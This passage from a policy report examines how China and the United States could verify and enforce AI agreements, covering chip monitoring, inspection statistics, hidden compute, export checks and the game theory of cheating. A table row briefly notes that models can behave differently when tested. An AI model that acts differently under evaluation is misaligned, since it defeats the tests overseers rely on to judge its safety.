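They also liked a simpler device, which they thought would need only minor changes to existing technology. It limits how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection is enough for a chatbot, because written questions and answers contain little data. It would be far too slow for a large training run spread over many groups, because the chips must keep exchanging updates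 to the model. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

### How the methods fit together

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the declared work produce the model as claimed? Does the model have the properties the rule requires? Has the owner accounted for everything its known data centres did? Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips? They consider only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months.

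They propose six layers of verification and think that each, if a government built it fully, could answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Gives the most detailed view of a chip's work | A government may not trust the supplier, and some chips may need replacing |
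| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Operators could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much work the chips did, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Operators could add them to existing chips | Needs trusted clusters and has unsolved technical problems |
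| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | A government may be able to act alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

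The layers are more useful together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers would miss a breach half the time. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. If they all depended on the same faulty chip, they might all fail at once, and the chance of missing it would stay at one in two. An agreement would therefore probably do better with one good technical layer and one good source of human information than with two devices that use the same data.

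Baker and colleagues based their conclusions on published research, 18 interviews with experts and their own analysis. They had no trial of a complete layer to draw on. They think the three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They say the technical layers would probably not stop a determined government until engineers had solved a list of research problems. Their working paper had not yet been through formal peer review.

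Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check that no large training run is taking place. They would first find the chips, then rule out sites that could not take part in such a run, and then examine how the chips at the remaining sites were used. The last step resembles financial auditing. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its owner can prove what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, 200,000 are unexplained.

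At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those hours would provide about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a third of the amount Scher and colleagues want to ban, but 29 times the amount above which they want monitoring. The same audit could therefore be accurate enough to enforce the ban but not the monitoring rule.

Both reports find that the methods most ready for use depend on people, while the methods that would best protect secrets need the most research. Scher and Thiergart think that more access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, if no device can prove what a chip is doing, an inspector can monitor it in person. How much access either government would tolerate is largely a political question.

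### What random inspections can show

Inspectors do not have to visit every site. Suppose that 2 percent of declared sites break the rules and that an inspector who visits one always notices. Each randomly chosen visit then has a 98 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If the visits are independent, the chance that 100 of them find at least one breach is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87 percent. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

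| Share of declared sites in breach | Chance that an inspector notices a breach on site | Number of visits | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100 | 87% |
| 2% | 100% | 149 | 95% |
| 2% | 50% | 100 | 63% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 100 | 18% |

The last row is the most important for frontier AI because a forbidden training run might involve only one site in 500. Inspectors making 100 random visits would have only an 18 percent chance of finding it. That is just short of the chance needed to deter the government in the earlier example, which would cheat unless its chance of being caught was more than 20 percent.

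Inspectors can improve their odds of detecting a violation by visiting large sites more often, since few data centres can support a frontier training run. If only 20 of the 500 sites were big enough, inspectors could visit all 20. Continuous monitoring equipment would also help, because an inspector who comes once a year sees only what is happening that day.

The same calculation applies to re-running samples of a training run or proving a sample of a model's replies. It covers only what the owner has declared. If a country declared 500 sites that all complied and hid one more, inspectors would find no violation however many times they visited the 500.

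### Undeclared computing power

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. Most of the detail in these proposals concerns sites inspectors already know about, with less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They think governments could technically control known sites and track new chips today if the controls were strict enough and included the power to shut a site down, but they are much less confident about finding hidden chips. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, so controlling known sites and tracking new chips would be harder in practice than they suggest.

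Compliance is harder to check because nobody has published a complete list of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Using public sources, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The buildings it had identified held only about 15 percent of the world total, though it had looked only for large ones.

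Intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch, and most of the 4.5 million chips are probably doing ordinary work for owners with no reason to publish a list. But 1 percent of them is 45,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues count the use of a few thousand for several months as large-scale. An agreement would therefore need to start with a thorough inventory. If inspectors got that right and then tracked every new chip, they would not have to keep searching for old ones.

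Tracking new chips is easier while few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow chips from these companies' factories to data centres. Foreigners would find it harder to count chips designed and made in China unless Beijing let inspectors into its factories. McGuire expected China's output to be small in 2026, but the problem would get worse as its chip industry grew.

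Satellites and electricity records can reveal very large data centres, but small ones are harder to find because they look more like other buildings and there are many more buildings to check. A group of scattered sites working together could also matter more than any one of them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

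Better algorithms make all of this harder, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable before the other tasks do. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, but a new algorithm is much harder to detect than a data centre.

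Distillation also weakens the link between compute and ability, because a distilled model may be more capable than its own training compute suggests. The model it was distilled from might have been trained in another country, under different rules.

Inspectors cannot prove that nobody has hidden chips, however many buildings they check, though finding one hidden data centre would disprove it. They can only become more confident that no hidden site exists by searching in several ways and finding nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists the uneven burden of proving negatives among the main challenges.

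Human sources are especially useful because a secret project needs staff. If 200 people knew about a project and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since colleagues share loyalties and fears, but the example shows why large projects are harder to keep secret.

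*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by the access they need. Some, called national technical means, need little or no permission from the country under suspicion. These would matter most against undeclared compute, because a government hiding a data centre would not volunteer it for inspection. An agreement could still help by letting one side demand a visit to a suspicious building. Baker and colleagues note that governments could treat a refusal as a breach, even if nobody learned what was inside.

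### Which claims inspectors could check

The table groups some possible claims by what the evidence supports at the end of 2026. Claims in the first group depend on the host country granting access where inspectors need it.

| When | Claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Now | A declared data centre has the number of chips that its owner says | Inspectors can count them |
| Now | A declared data centre is switched off | Inspectors and cameras can confirm it |
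| Now | A model that anyone can download fails a particular safety test | Anyone can run the test |
| After more research | Customers are getting the model that testers approved | A prototype exists, but it is expensive |
| After more research | A declared training run used the stated code, data and compute | Re-running needs computers that both sides trust |
| After more research | Known data centres had too little unexplained time for a forbidden run | Sensors and auditing methods need testing |
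| Perhaps never | No undeclared AI compute exists anywhere | Searches can lower the probability but not remove it |
| Perhaps never | A model will behave safely in every situation | Tests cover only some situations, and models can behave differently when tested |

"More research" could take very different amounts of time. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed would need years. They estimated that a processor beside the chip would take two years, which had nearly passed by the autumn of 2026, but this was an estimate of what engineers could do if someone paid for the work, not a prediction. On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, still judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. He says that he is not an expert, but his conclusion fits the published designs and prototypes.

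He adds that a treaty to pause training would, for now, probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let owners switch the data centres back on for permitted work. A country would lose much less by accepting a limit on training if its hospitals and businesses could keep using the AI they already had.

The promises that Beijing and Washington have discussed most are not the easiest to check. Checking a rule that humans must take part in military decisions would require knowing what happens inside weapons and command posts. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Counting chips in commercial data centres would be much easier, but neither government has publicly proposed it.

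McGuire's "impossible" is therefore too strong for many claims about declared sites. It is closer to the truth for a ban on all dangerous training anywhere, if verification means certainty, but nuclear agreements did not provide certainty either. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concluded that, if governments prepared in time, they could reduce the foreseeable problems of checking AI to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. They would also need an initial system, which could be incomplete if it had the authority to close its gaps quickly.

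The parties to an AI agreement would also have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven, and the two sides never agreed on a number. According to War on the Rocks, both figures reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with, and neither came from a technical expert.

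## Whether China and the United States would accept such checks

Khrushchev refused to allow more than three inspections a year partly because he thought the inspectors would spy. Governments still worry about this, and the worry isn't always an excuse for cheating. An inspector who can see whether a country is breaking an agreement can usually also see things that would be useful to an enemy.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

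Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason countries rarely agree to limit their weapons. Checks must be likely enough to detect cheating that they deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If every check strict enough to deter cheating would reveal too much, no deal is possible.

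In their model, leaving out the discount for later gains, a state keeps a limit if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where τ is the chance that the other side detects secret work in a given period, λ is the chance that the work succeeds in that period, S is the benefit the state would lose if the deal collapsed, G is what it would gain from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the work.

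Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. The chance of detection must then be at least 39 percent if secret work has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 94 percent if it has a 20 percent chance. A country that would accept inspections catching at most 60 percent of breaches could make a deal with its rival in the first case but not in the second. Fast progress in AI therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, even if neither country becomes less honest.

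The model assumes that a successful project soon becomes known. That assumption fits missiles better than AI models, which a government could use in secret for months. The chance of detection might therefore have to be even higher.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only breaches, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Sacks's remark that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" would then be wrong about any breach that inspectors could find with enough access. But inspectors could miss a copied model or a new algorithm even with unlimited access.

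A government that has stopped a banned activity may still obstruct inspectors because of what else they could learn. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had both hidden the programmes and protected him. Saddam had good reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials, however, took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. An AI agreement that treated every refused inspection as a breach could lead to the same mistake.

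Countries may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem by limiting large warships, which spies and journalists could count without permission.

The 1987 missile treaty shows a way to reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled for narrower access and a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their military was using secrecy mainly to hide incompetence.

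These cases support the theory, but when talks fail for several reasons, it is easy to blame the trade-off afterwards. The Soviet change of mind also shows that leaders can judge the same risk differently even when the technology has not changed.

### What inspectors might learn in a data centre

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse in closed countries. It is worst when a forbidden activity looks like civilian work, can happen quickly at many sites and takes place in buildings that hold other secrets. AI has most of these features. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) similarly argue in *Dual Use Deception* that military uses of a technology are harder to limit when they are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and when the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy.

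Some Chinese AI computing is military. FDD (2026), from an American think tank that favours a hard line on China, cites a New York Times report that the Chinese armed forces had sought advanced Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. Beijing is very unlikely to let Americans inspect computers used for such work, and Washington would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to sites that serve the Pentagon or US intelligence agencies.

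China might find a simple count of its chips harder to accept than some more complicated checks. An inventory would show how many smuggled American chips its companies had, and serial numbers might lead investigators to their suppliers. Washington could then close the smuggling routes.

For American companies, the greatest risk is the theft of a model's weights. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. An inspector who never touches the computers could still learn about the building's guards, power supply and network connections.

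Other information is less sensitive. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand many general technical measures of AI, so publishing them would probably not change the balance between the countries. Negotiators could start with these measures and, for anything more sensitive, use devices that give inspectors only a yes or no answer.

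The two governments could also limit an agreement to what each can observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. McGuire expects better AI to make American intelligence more effective, which might allow broader agreements without inspectors if China accepted this American advantage.

### American export checks in China

The United States has checked for decades whether Chinese buyers use sensitive American goods as promised. GAO's *Export Controls* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the checks worked badly at first. In fiscal years 1990–93 the Commerce Department completed only 37 of the 77 checks it requested on Chinese buyers before deciding on export licences, and one of the seven it requested on goods already delivered.

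Officials blamed China's sensitivity about sovereignty, as well as the cost and distances involved. But the United States had also given China little reason to cooperate. The Commerce Department approved nine of the applications for which it had cancelled checks, and the embassy official responsible for the checks spent much of his time promoting American exports.

The Pentagon had much better access to American satellites awaiting launch in China. It insisted on continuous monitoring, and its staff took part in five launch campaigns between December 1989 and January 1993. China presumably accepted this because it would otherwise have lost the business.

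The Commerce Department got better access after a presidential summit in June 1998. In 2000 it announced its 100th check and praised China's cooperation. Yet *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) says China had frustrated American teams for years before the two governments agreed on new procedures in April 2004. In October, Kenneth Juster, the US official in charge of export controls, said the teams no longer met "any resistance" and had found no misuse. He added that countries that allowed checks could expect more flexible licensing. According to BIS (2006), the Commerce bureau that runs the checks, both governments still considered full implementation essential two years later, which suggests they had not yet achieved it.

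The table gives more recent figures from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They cover selected checks on goods already delivered to mainland China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Checks |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The increase in 2023 followed a change in US policy. In October 2022 the United States announced that it would restrict exports to companies whose governments prevented checks, and blacklist those companies if the obstruction continued. The end of China's pandemic restrictions probably helped too.

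The 642 checks covered about one in every 14,600 exports. That ratio understates the programme's reach, because the total includes ordinary goods that need no licence. More seriously, American officials did not always use their permission to inspect or follow up on the results. They never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, which the inspector general blamed on poor management in Washington rather than Chinese obstruction. In 13 other cases, they failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list.

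China now also demands checks on how foreign organisations use the controlled goods it supplies. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, it keeps a watch list of those that fail to cooperate. This gives China and the United States a basis for reciprocal visits.

Washington could use the existing arrangement to check the H200 chips it allows China to buy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends on-site visits mainly for high-risk exports because the visits take a lot of work. Its *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that video inspections would be cheaper but easier to fake, perhaps with AI-generated images. Neither method would cover Chinese-made chips, whose owners could refuse inspection without losing an American licence.

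Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023) reported that Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, discussed expectations for official visits while in Beijing in August 2023. But in 2026, relations between the two countries were making private checks harder. A lawyer told Kharon, a company that sells compliance information, that Chinese distributors might become less willing to identify their customers after Beijing told businesses to ignore some US sanctions. Stratfor's *China Levies New Restrictions on U.S. Due Diligence Companies* (2026) reported that on 5 August 2026 China banned dealings with seven American companies that investigate business partners.

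### Laboratory exchanges and international inspectors

In the mid-1990s, the American nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese counterparts on ways to protect and account for nuclear material, and discussed technology for verifying arms control. In 1998 they demonstrated some of their methods at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing.

The programme stopped soon afterwards, as Americans became alarmed about Chinese spying. The Cox report of 1999 accused China of stealing nuclear weapons designs, which Beijing denied. The alleged theft went well beyond anything done in the exchanges, but contact between weapons scientists became politically difficult. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a joint training centre in Beijing.

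These exchanges developed inspection tools but gave neither country the right to inspect the other, so they are a better precedent for joint research on AI verification than for a treaty. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) want American national laboratories to help run unofficial technical talks on AI. Both are from Sandia, which has experience of this work.

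China has also admitted international inspectors. Under an agreement that took effect in 1989, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect the civilian nuclear facilities that China lists. The United States has a similar agreement. Since both countries may legally keep nuclear weapons, the IAEA isn't checking whether either has a secret weapons programme. An AI agreement on the same terms would let inspectors into only the data centres each government chose and would exclude military ones.

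The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 goes further. Its inspectors have made hundreds of visits to declared Chinese sites, including commercial chemical plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The inspected country may cover equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work between rivals.

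China appears comfortable with the organisation that enforces the convention. Concordia AI reports that China and the organisation recently held a joint workshop on AI and chemical safety. Beijing might find an international body easier to accept than American officials, but Iraq's experience would give it reason to fear that the CIA would infiltrate the inspectors.

An inspection in 1993 still affects Chinese attitudes to inspections. The United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of dispute, Saudi officials searched the ship in port with American experts present and found none. The United States refused to apologise. An AI agreement would need rules for what the accuser owes after a false alarm, or each mistaken accusation could make the next inspection harder to arrange.

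### The dispute over chip tracking

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips. It was concerned about "back doors", hidden features that would let an outsider monitor or control a chip. Nvidia denied that its products had any.

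Beijing had some grounds for concern. In May 2025 members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In August Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they suspected might be diverted to China. But a plan to add tracking to future chips isn't evidence that the H20 had a back door, and the regulator published none. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it a commercial reason to make them wary of Nvidia.

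Inspectors might need the same kind of location check to enforce a compute limit, but under the American proposal the information would help the US government find smuggled chips. Under an agreement, both countries would be subject to the device and could examine it, and neither could use it to switch off the other's chips. Chinese officials would still be reluctant to accept a design that Congress had first required for export controls.

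Developing the checks jointly could make them more acceptable to both countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether different kinds of joint research would spread dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It finds verification tools and shared protocols suitable for cooperation. Shih and colleagues draw lessons from past cooperation between the two countries and discuss how to develop such tools so that both sides trust them. Joint development would also meet part of Cai's objection to compliance systems written by Washington alone.

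### American reluctance

The United States has often wanted other countries to be more open than it was willing to be itself. In 2001 it rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that inspections would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a short-notice inspection that might threaten national security.

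AI companies would raise the same objections. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector in America could also count as exporting it to China, so Congress or the Commerce Department might have to create an exception.

American companies do not reject verification altogether. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But asking for such tools is much easier than admitting Chinese inspectors, and the outside evaluators Amodei has proposed may not satisfy Beijing.

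### How much checking each commitment needs

The table starts with the commitments that depend least on checking. A commitment that nobody can verify may still need little checking if neither country has much reason to break it.

| Commitment | Checking needed | What checks could expose | Is it impossible to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | Almost none | Weaknesses in a country's models | No, the recipient can try the methods |
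| Incident notification | Little at first | Failures and security flaws | Partly, because some incidents could stay hidden |
| Human control of nuclear use | Little, because neither wants to give up control | Nuclear command systems | Yes, at any acceptable level of access |
| Agreed tests before release | Moderate | Unreleased models and dangerous answers | No for public models, though tests can miss dangers |
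| Compute limits | High | Chip supplies, military work and site security | No for declared sites, but hidden sites remain a problem |
| A worldwide halt | Very high | Sensitive sites and research throughout the country | Yes if it requires certainty, perhaps not if it allows some risk |

Exchanging test methods is the easiest check for China and the United States to accept. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises, according to AI Safety China. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel" and presents it as a modest, pragmatic option. Researchers have begun with even less sensitive material. In March 2026, members of the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance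 Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

Governments could hide some AI incidents, but probably not many that harmed foreign companies. Hugging Face, for example, could itself report the July 2026 attack. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a system modelled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. It would include technical officials and companies, and the two sides would review incidents afterwards. China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. A warning channel should therefore be separate from meetings that either government might cancel in protest.

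To check that humans control a country's nuclear weapons, inspectors would need access to the systems the country most needs to protect in a war, and they might learn how to disrupt a retaliatory strike. McGuire is therefore right that a promise to keep humans in control is impossible to verify in practice. The lack of verification matters less than it would for a limit on frontier models, because neither government is much tempted to break the promise.

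Tests before release involve a milder trade-off. Outside testers can question a model without seeing its weights, although they might copy some of its abilities through distillation. Limiting the number of questions would reduce that risk but make the tests less thorough. After release, either country could repeat some tests and look for signs that the developer had skipped them. Models kept for internal use would be much harder to check.

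A compute limit would be much harder for both governments to accept. They could begin with a few large commercial data centres and exclude military sites, but each would worry that the other might move forbidden work to the excluded sites. China would also have to reveal some of its chip supplies. It might agree if Washington promised not to use this information to enforce export controls, though Congress would probably object to what looked like an amnesty for smuggling.

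The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would still let people use current, safe systems. At a declared site, a full shutdown would expose fewer secrets than a limit on training, because inspectors could confirm that the computers were off without knowing what they had been used for, but if some computers kept running for permitted work, inspectors would need to know more.

A halt would need stricter checks overall, for a reason Coe and Vaynman give in comparing nuclear limits. One hidden bomb changes the balance more under a ban, when the other side has none, than under an agreement that allows a hundred weapons. Similarly, one secret AI project could give its owner a much larger advantage if everyone else had stopped. Inspectors would therefore have to search more widely for hidden data centres, probably including on military bases, where both countries would least want to admit them.

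## What would make breaking an agreement costly

A government may break an AI agreement even if it expects inspectors to catch it. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

### The condition for keeping an agreement

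A government that has signed an agreement does better to keep it if

p × L ≥ G

where p is the chance that the other side catches a breach, L is what the government would then lose, and G is what it would gain by cheating. Suppose, purely for illustration, that G is 10 and L is 20. If p is 0.4, the expected loss is 8, so cheating pays. If p is 0.6, the expected loss is 12, so it doesn't. The break-even point is 0.5.

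Deciding whether to break an agreement is different from deciding whether to sign one. A government may prefer a race less than an agreement that both sides keep, but still want most an agreement that only its rival keeps.

L, the loss Beijing expects if it is caught cheating, depends on whether it believes Washington's threat. If Beijing sees only an even chance that Washington would impose a penalty of 20, L is 10, and cheating would be worthwhile unless Beijing was certain it would be caught. Under the Phase One trade deal, for example, everyone could see that China had missed its targets, but Washington added no tariffs.

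The gain from breaking an agreement (G) may be smaller than it first appears. A secret project to build a stronger model could go wrong and harm the country running it, so a government that worries about losing control of AI should subtract that risk from its expected gain. For some rules, G is low even for a government that doesn't worry about this. China would gain little from helping terrorists make a biological weapon, so a modest penalty might be enough to make it enforce a ban on models that could help them.

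### Catching a breach in time

The condition treats the cheater as keeping its gain even if the other side catches it. Whether it does depends largely on timing.

Suppose a secret Chinese project needs twelve months to produce a model that offers a real military advantage. If American intelligence notices the project in month four, takes two months to confirm the finding, and Washington takes three more to impose a penalty, the penalty arrives in month nine, before the project is finished. If American intelligence first notices it in month eight, the same five-month delay means the penalty arrives in month thirteen. Washington could still punish China, but China would have the model, and no inspector could be sure that China had deleted every copy.

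Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, worked out how long a delay an agreement can survive. In his model, two states share a benefit worth 1 a year while both cooperate. A state that cheats gets a larger amount, a, until the other notices and responds. Cooperation then ends for good, which costs the cheater c a year. The agreement holds if, for each state,

r × Δ ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z))

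where Δ is the delay before the response, z is the state's share of the benefit, ln is the natural logarithm, and r measures how heavily the state discounts the future. The table shows the longest delay the agreement can survive if a is 3 and c is 1. These numbers are illustrative too.

| What a benefit due in a year is worth today | State gets half of the benefit | State gets a fifth of the benefit |
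|---|---|---|
| 90% of its value (r = 0.1) | 4.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 61% (r = 0.5) | 11 months | 9 months |
| 37% (r = 1) | 6 months | 4 months |

Scientists took about five years to announce the illegal CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, which is long enough for even the most patient state in this table to profit from cheating. A government might discount the future heavily because its leaders are impatient or because they expect an agreement about today's AI to be obsolete within a year or two.

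The last column shows why lopsided agreements are harder to enforce. A state with a small share has less to lose if cooperation ends. Fearon adds that a weaker state will accept a worse deal, because having no agreement hurts it more.

### If AI could give a lasting lead

Repeated cooperation works because a country tempted to cheat expects to need the other side's cooperation later. If Chinese or American leaders believed that AI could give one country a permanent lead, they would have less reason to care about cooperation after gaining that lead.

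In the formula, this belief changes c. With equal shares and r at 0.1, the agreement survives a delay of up to 4.7 years if the cheater loses 1 a year after the collapse. If it loses nothing, the limit falls to 1.8 years. If the cheater would instead gain 0.6 a year from its lead, more than the 0.5 it received from cooperating, no response after it had secured that lead would be quick enough, so the other side would have to stop the project before then.

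Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier, so there is little evidence so far that any lead would be permanent. But AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a large one, and leaders who believe this can act on it before anyone knows whether it is true. Trump's talk of winning AI suggests that he at least takes the possibility seriously.

Game theorists also worry that cooperation will break down in any contest with a known end. If two players know that they will meet for the last time on Friday, neither has a reason to cooperate that day. Since each expects betrayal on Friday whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate on Thursday either, and so on back to the start. Fearon thinks this matters little because cooperation can survive if the players don't share a clear idea of when the end will come.

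An agreement might survive because nobody knows when, or whether, AI will produce a decisive lead. However, the country with the stronger research programme may see such a lead coming before its rival does. It would be most tempted to break the agreement just when its rival had the least warning.

### A longer future also makes bargaining harder

A permanent agreement would give the two governments more to lose by breaking it, because more future cooperation would be at stake. Fearon showed that it would also give them more to argue about before they sign.

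Suppose one version of a deal is worth 1 unit a year more to China than another. If China discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the difference is worth 10 units in total. At 50 percent, it is worth only 2. A more patient government therefore has more reason to hold out for the better version, and it loses less by waiting.

Fearon models the bargaining as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give way. In one example, winning leaves a state 20 percent better off than giving way, and both sides discount the future at 10 percent a year. In the least efficient outcome, they take a year on average to agree. By the same formula, they would take five years if they discounted the future at 2 percent a year. He cautions that the result may not hold when negotiators can split the difference, as they often can.

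A permanent ratio between American and Chinese computing power would be worth years of hard bargaining. The two countries could probably agree sooner on a one-year pause, but both would have less reason to keep it because breaking it would forfeit less future benefit. They could make the pause renewable, but each would then bargain harder over terms that might become permanent.

Fearon also expects governments to avoid serious bargaining when they doubt that an agreement can be enforced. They may discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The agreements of 2026 look much like this. They could also be an early framework for harder talks, a possibility Fearon mentions.

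### The available penalties

Washington could respond to a Chinese breach in several ways, most of which would cost the United States something.

| Penalty | What China would lose | How quickly it would hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the agreement | American restraint and any other benefits of the deal | At once | The United States loses its benefits too |
| Resuming American work that the deal had restricted | Protection from stronger American models | After months of training | It brings back the danger both sides wanted to avoid |
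| Cutting off cloud access | Rented computing power | Within days | China must have access to lose |
| Cutting off chips | Future deliveries | Over months or years | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Restricting trade | Export income | Within weeks or months | China can retaliate |
| Sanctioning companies | Foreign customers and suppliers | Within weeks | A military laboratory may have few of either |

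Ending the agreement and resuming restricted work would put both countries roughly where they would have been without a deal. Iklé called such responses "restorative" and thought them a poor deterrent. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes his summary of the cheater's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we’re even", meaning that a government could cheat, hope to escape notice, and expect to be no worse off if caught.

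Iklé thought that deterring violations required punishment that went beyond restoring the situation before the breach, and that the injured country had to show it would accept higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race to impose it. He doubted that governments would always do so. A country that discovers a breach may not want to endanger its other policies. Washington went ahead with the AI dialogue soon after it made the distillation charges. Those charges did not involve a breach of any AI agreement, but a trade truce or a planned summit could also give Washington a reason to overlook such a breach.

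Other countries may not help punish a violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's, because the violations did not threaten them. He also writes that many of America's allies had come to distrust its evidence. To stop ASML's sales to China, for example, the United States would need the Dutch government's help, and the Dutch would want proof. The disputed seismic signal from Lop Nur shows how hard that proof might be to provide.

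Withholding a future agreement can be a useful penalty when a breach is slow and reversible. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in violation of a 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States stayed in the treaty but later said it would not conclude a new strategic arms agreement while the violation remained. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down. The United States could wait six years because the radar was unfinished, but a secret AI model might be finished, copied and in use within a year.

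### Does maximum pressure raise the cost of cheating?

McGuire wants to close every loophole in the export controls before seeking a substantive agreement. If Washington did that, it could no longer threaten to close them after a breach.

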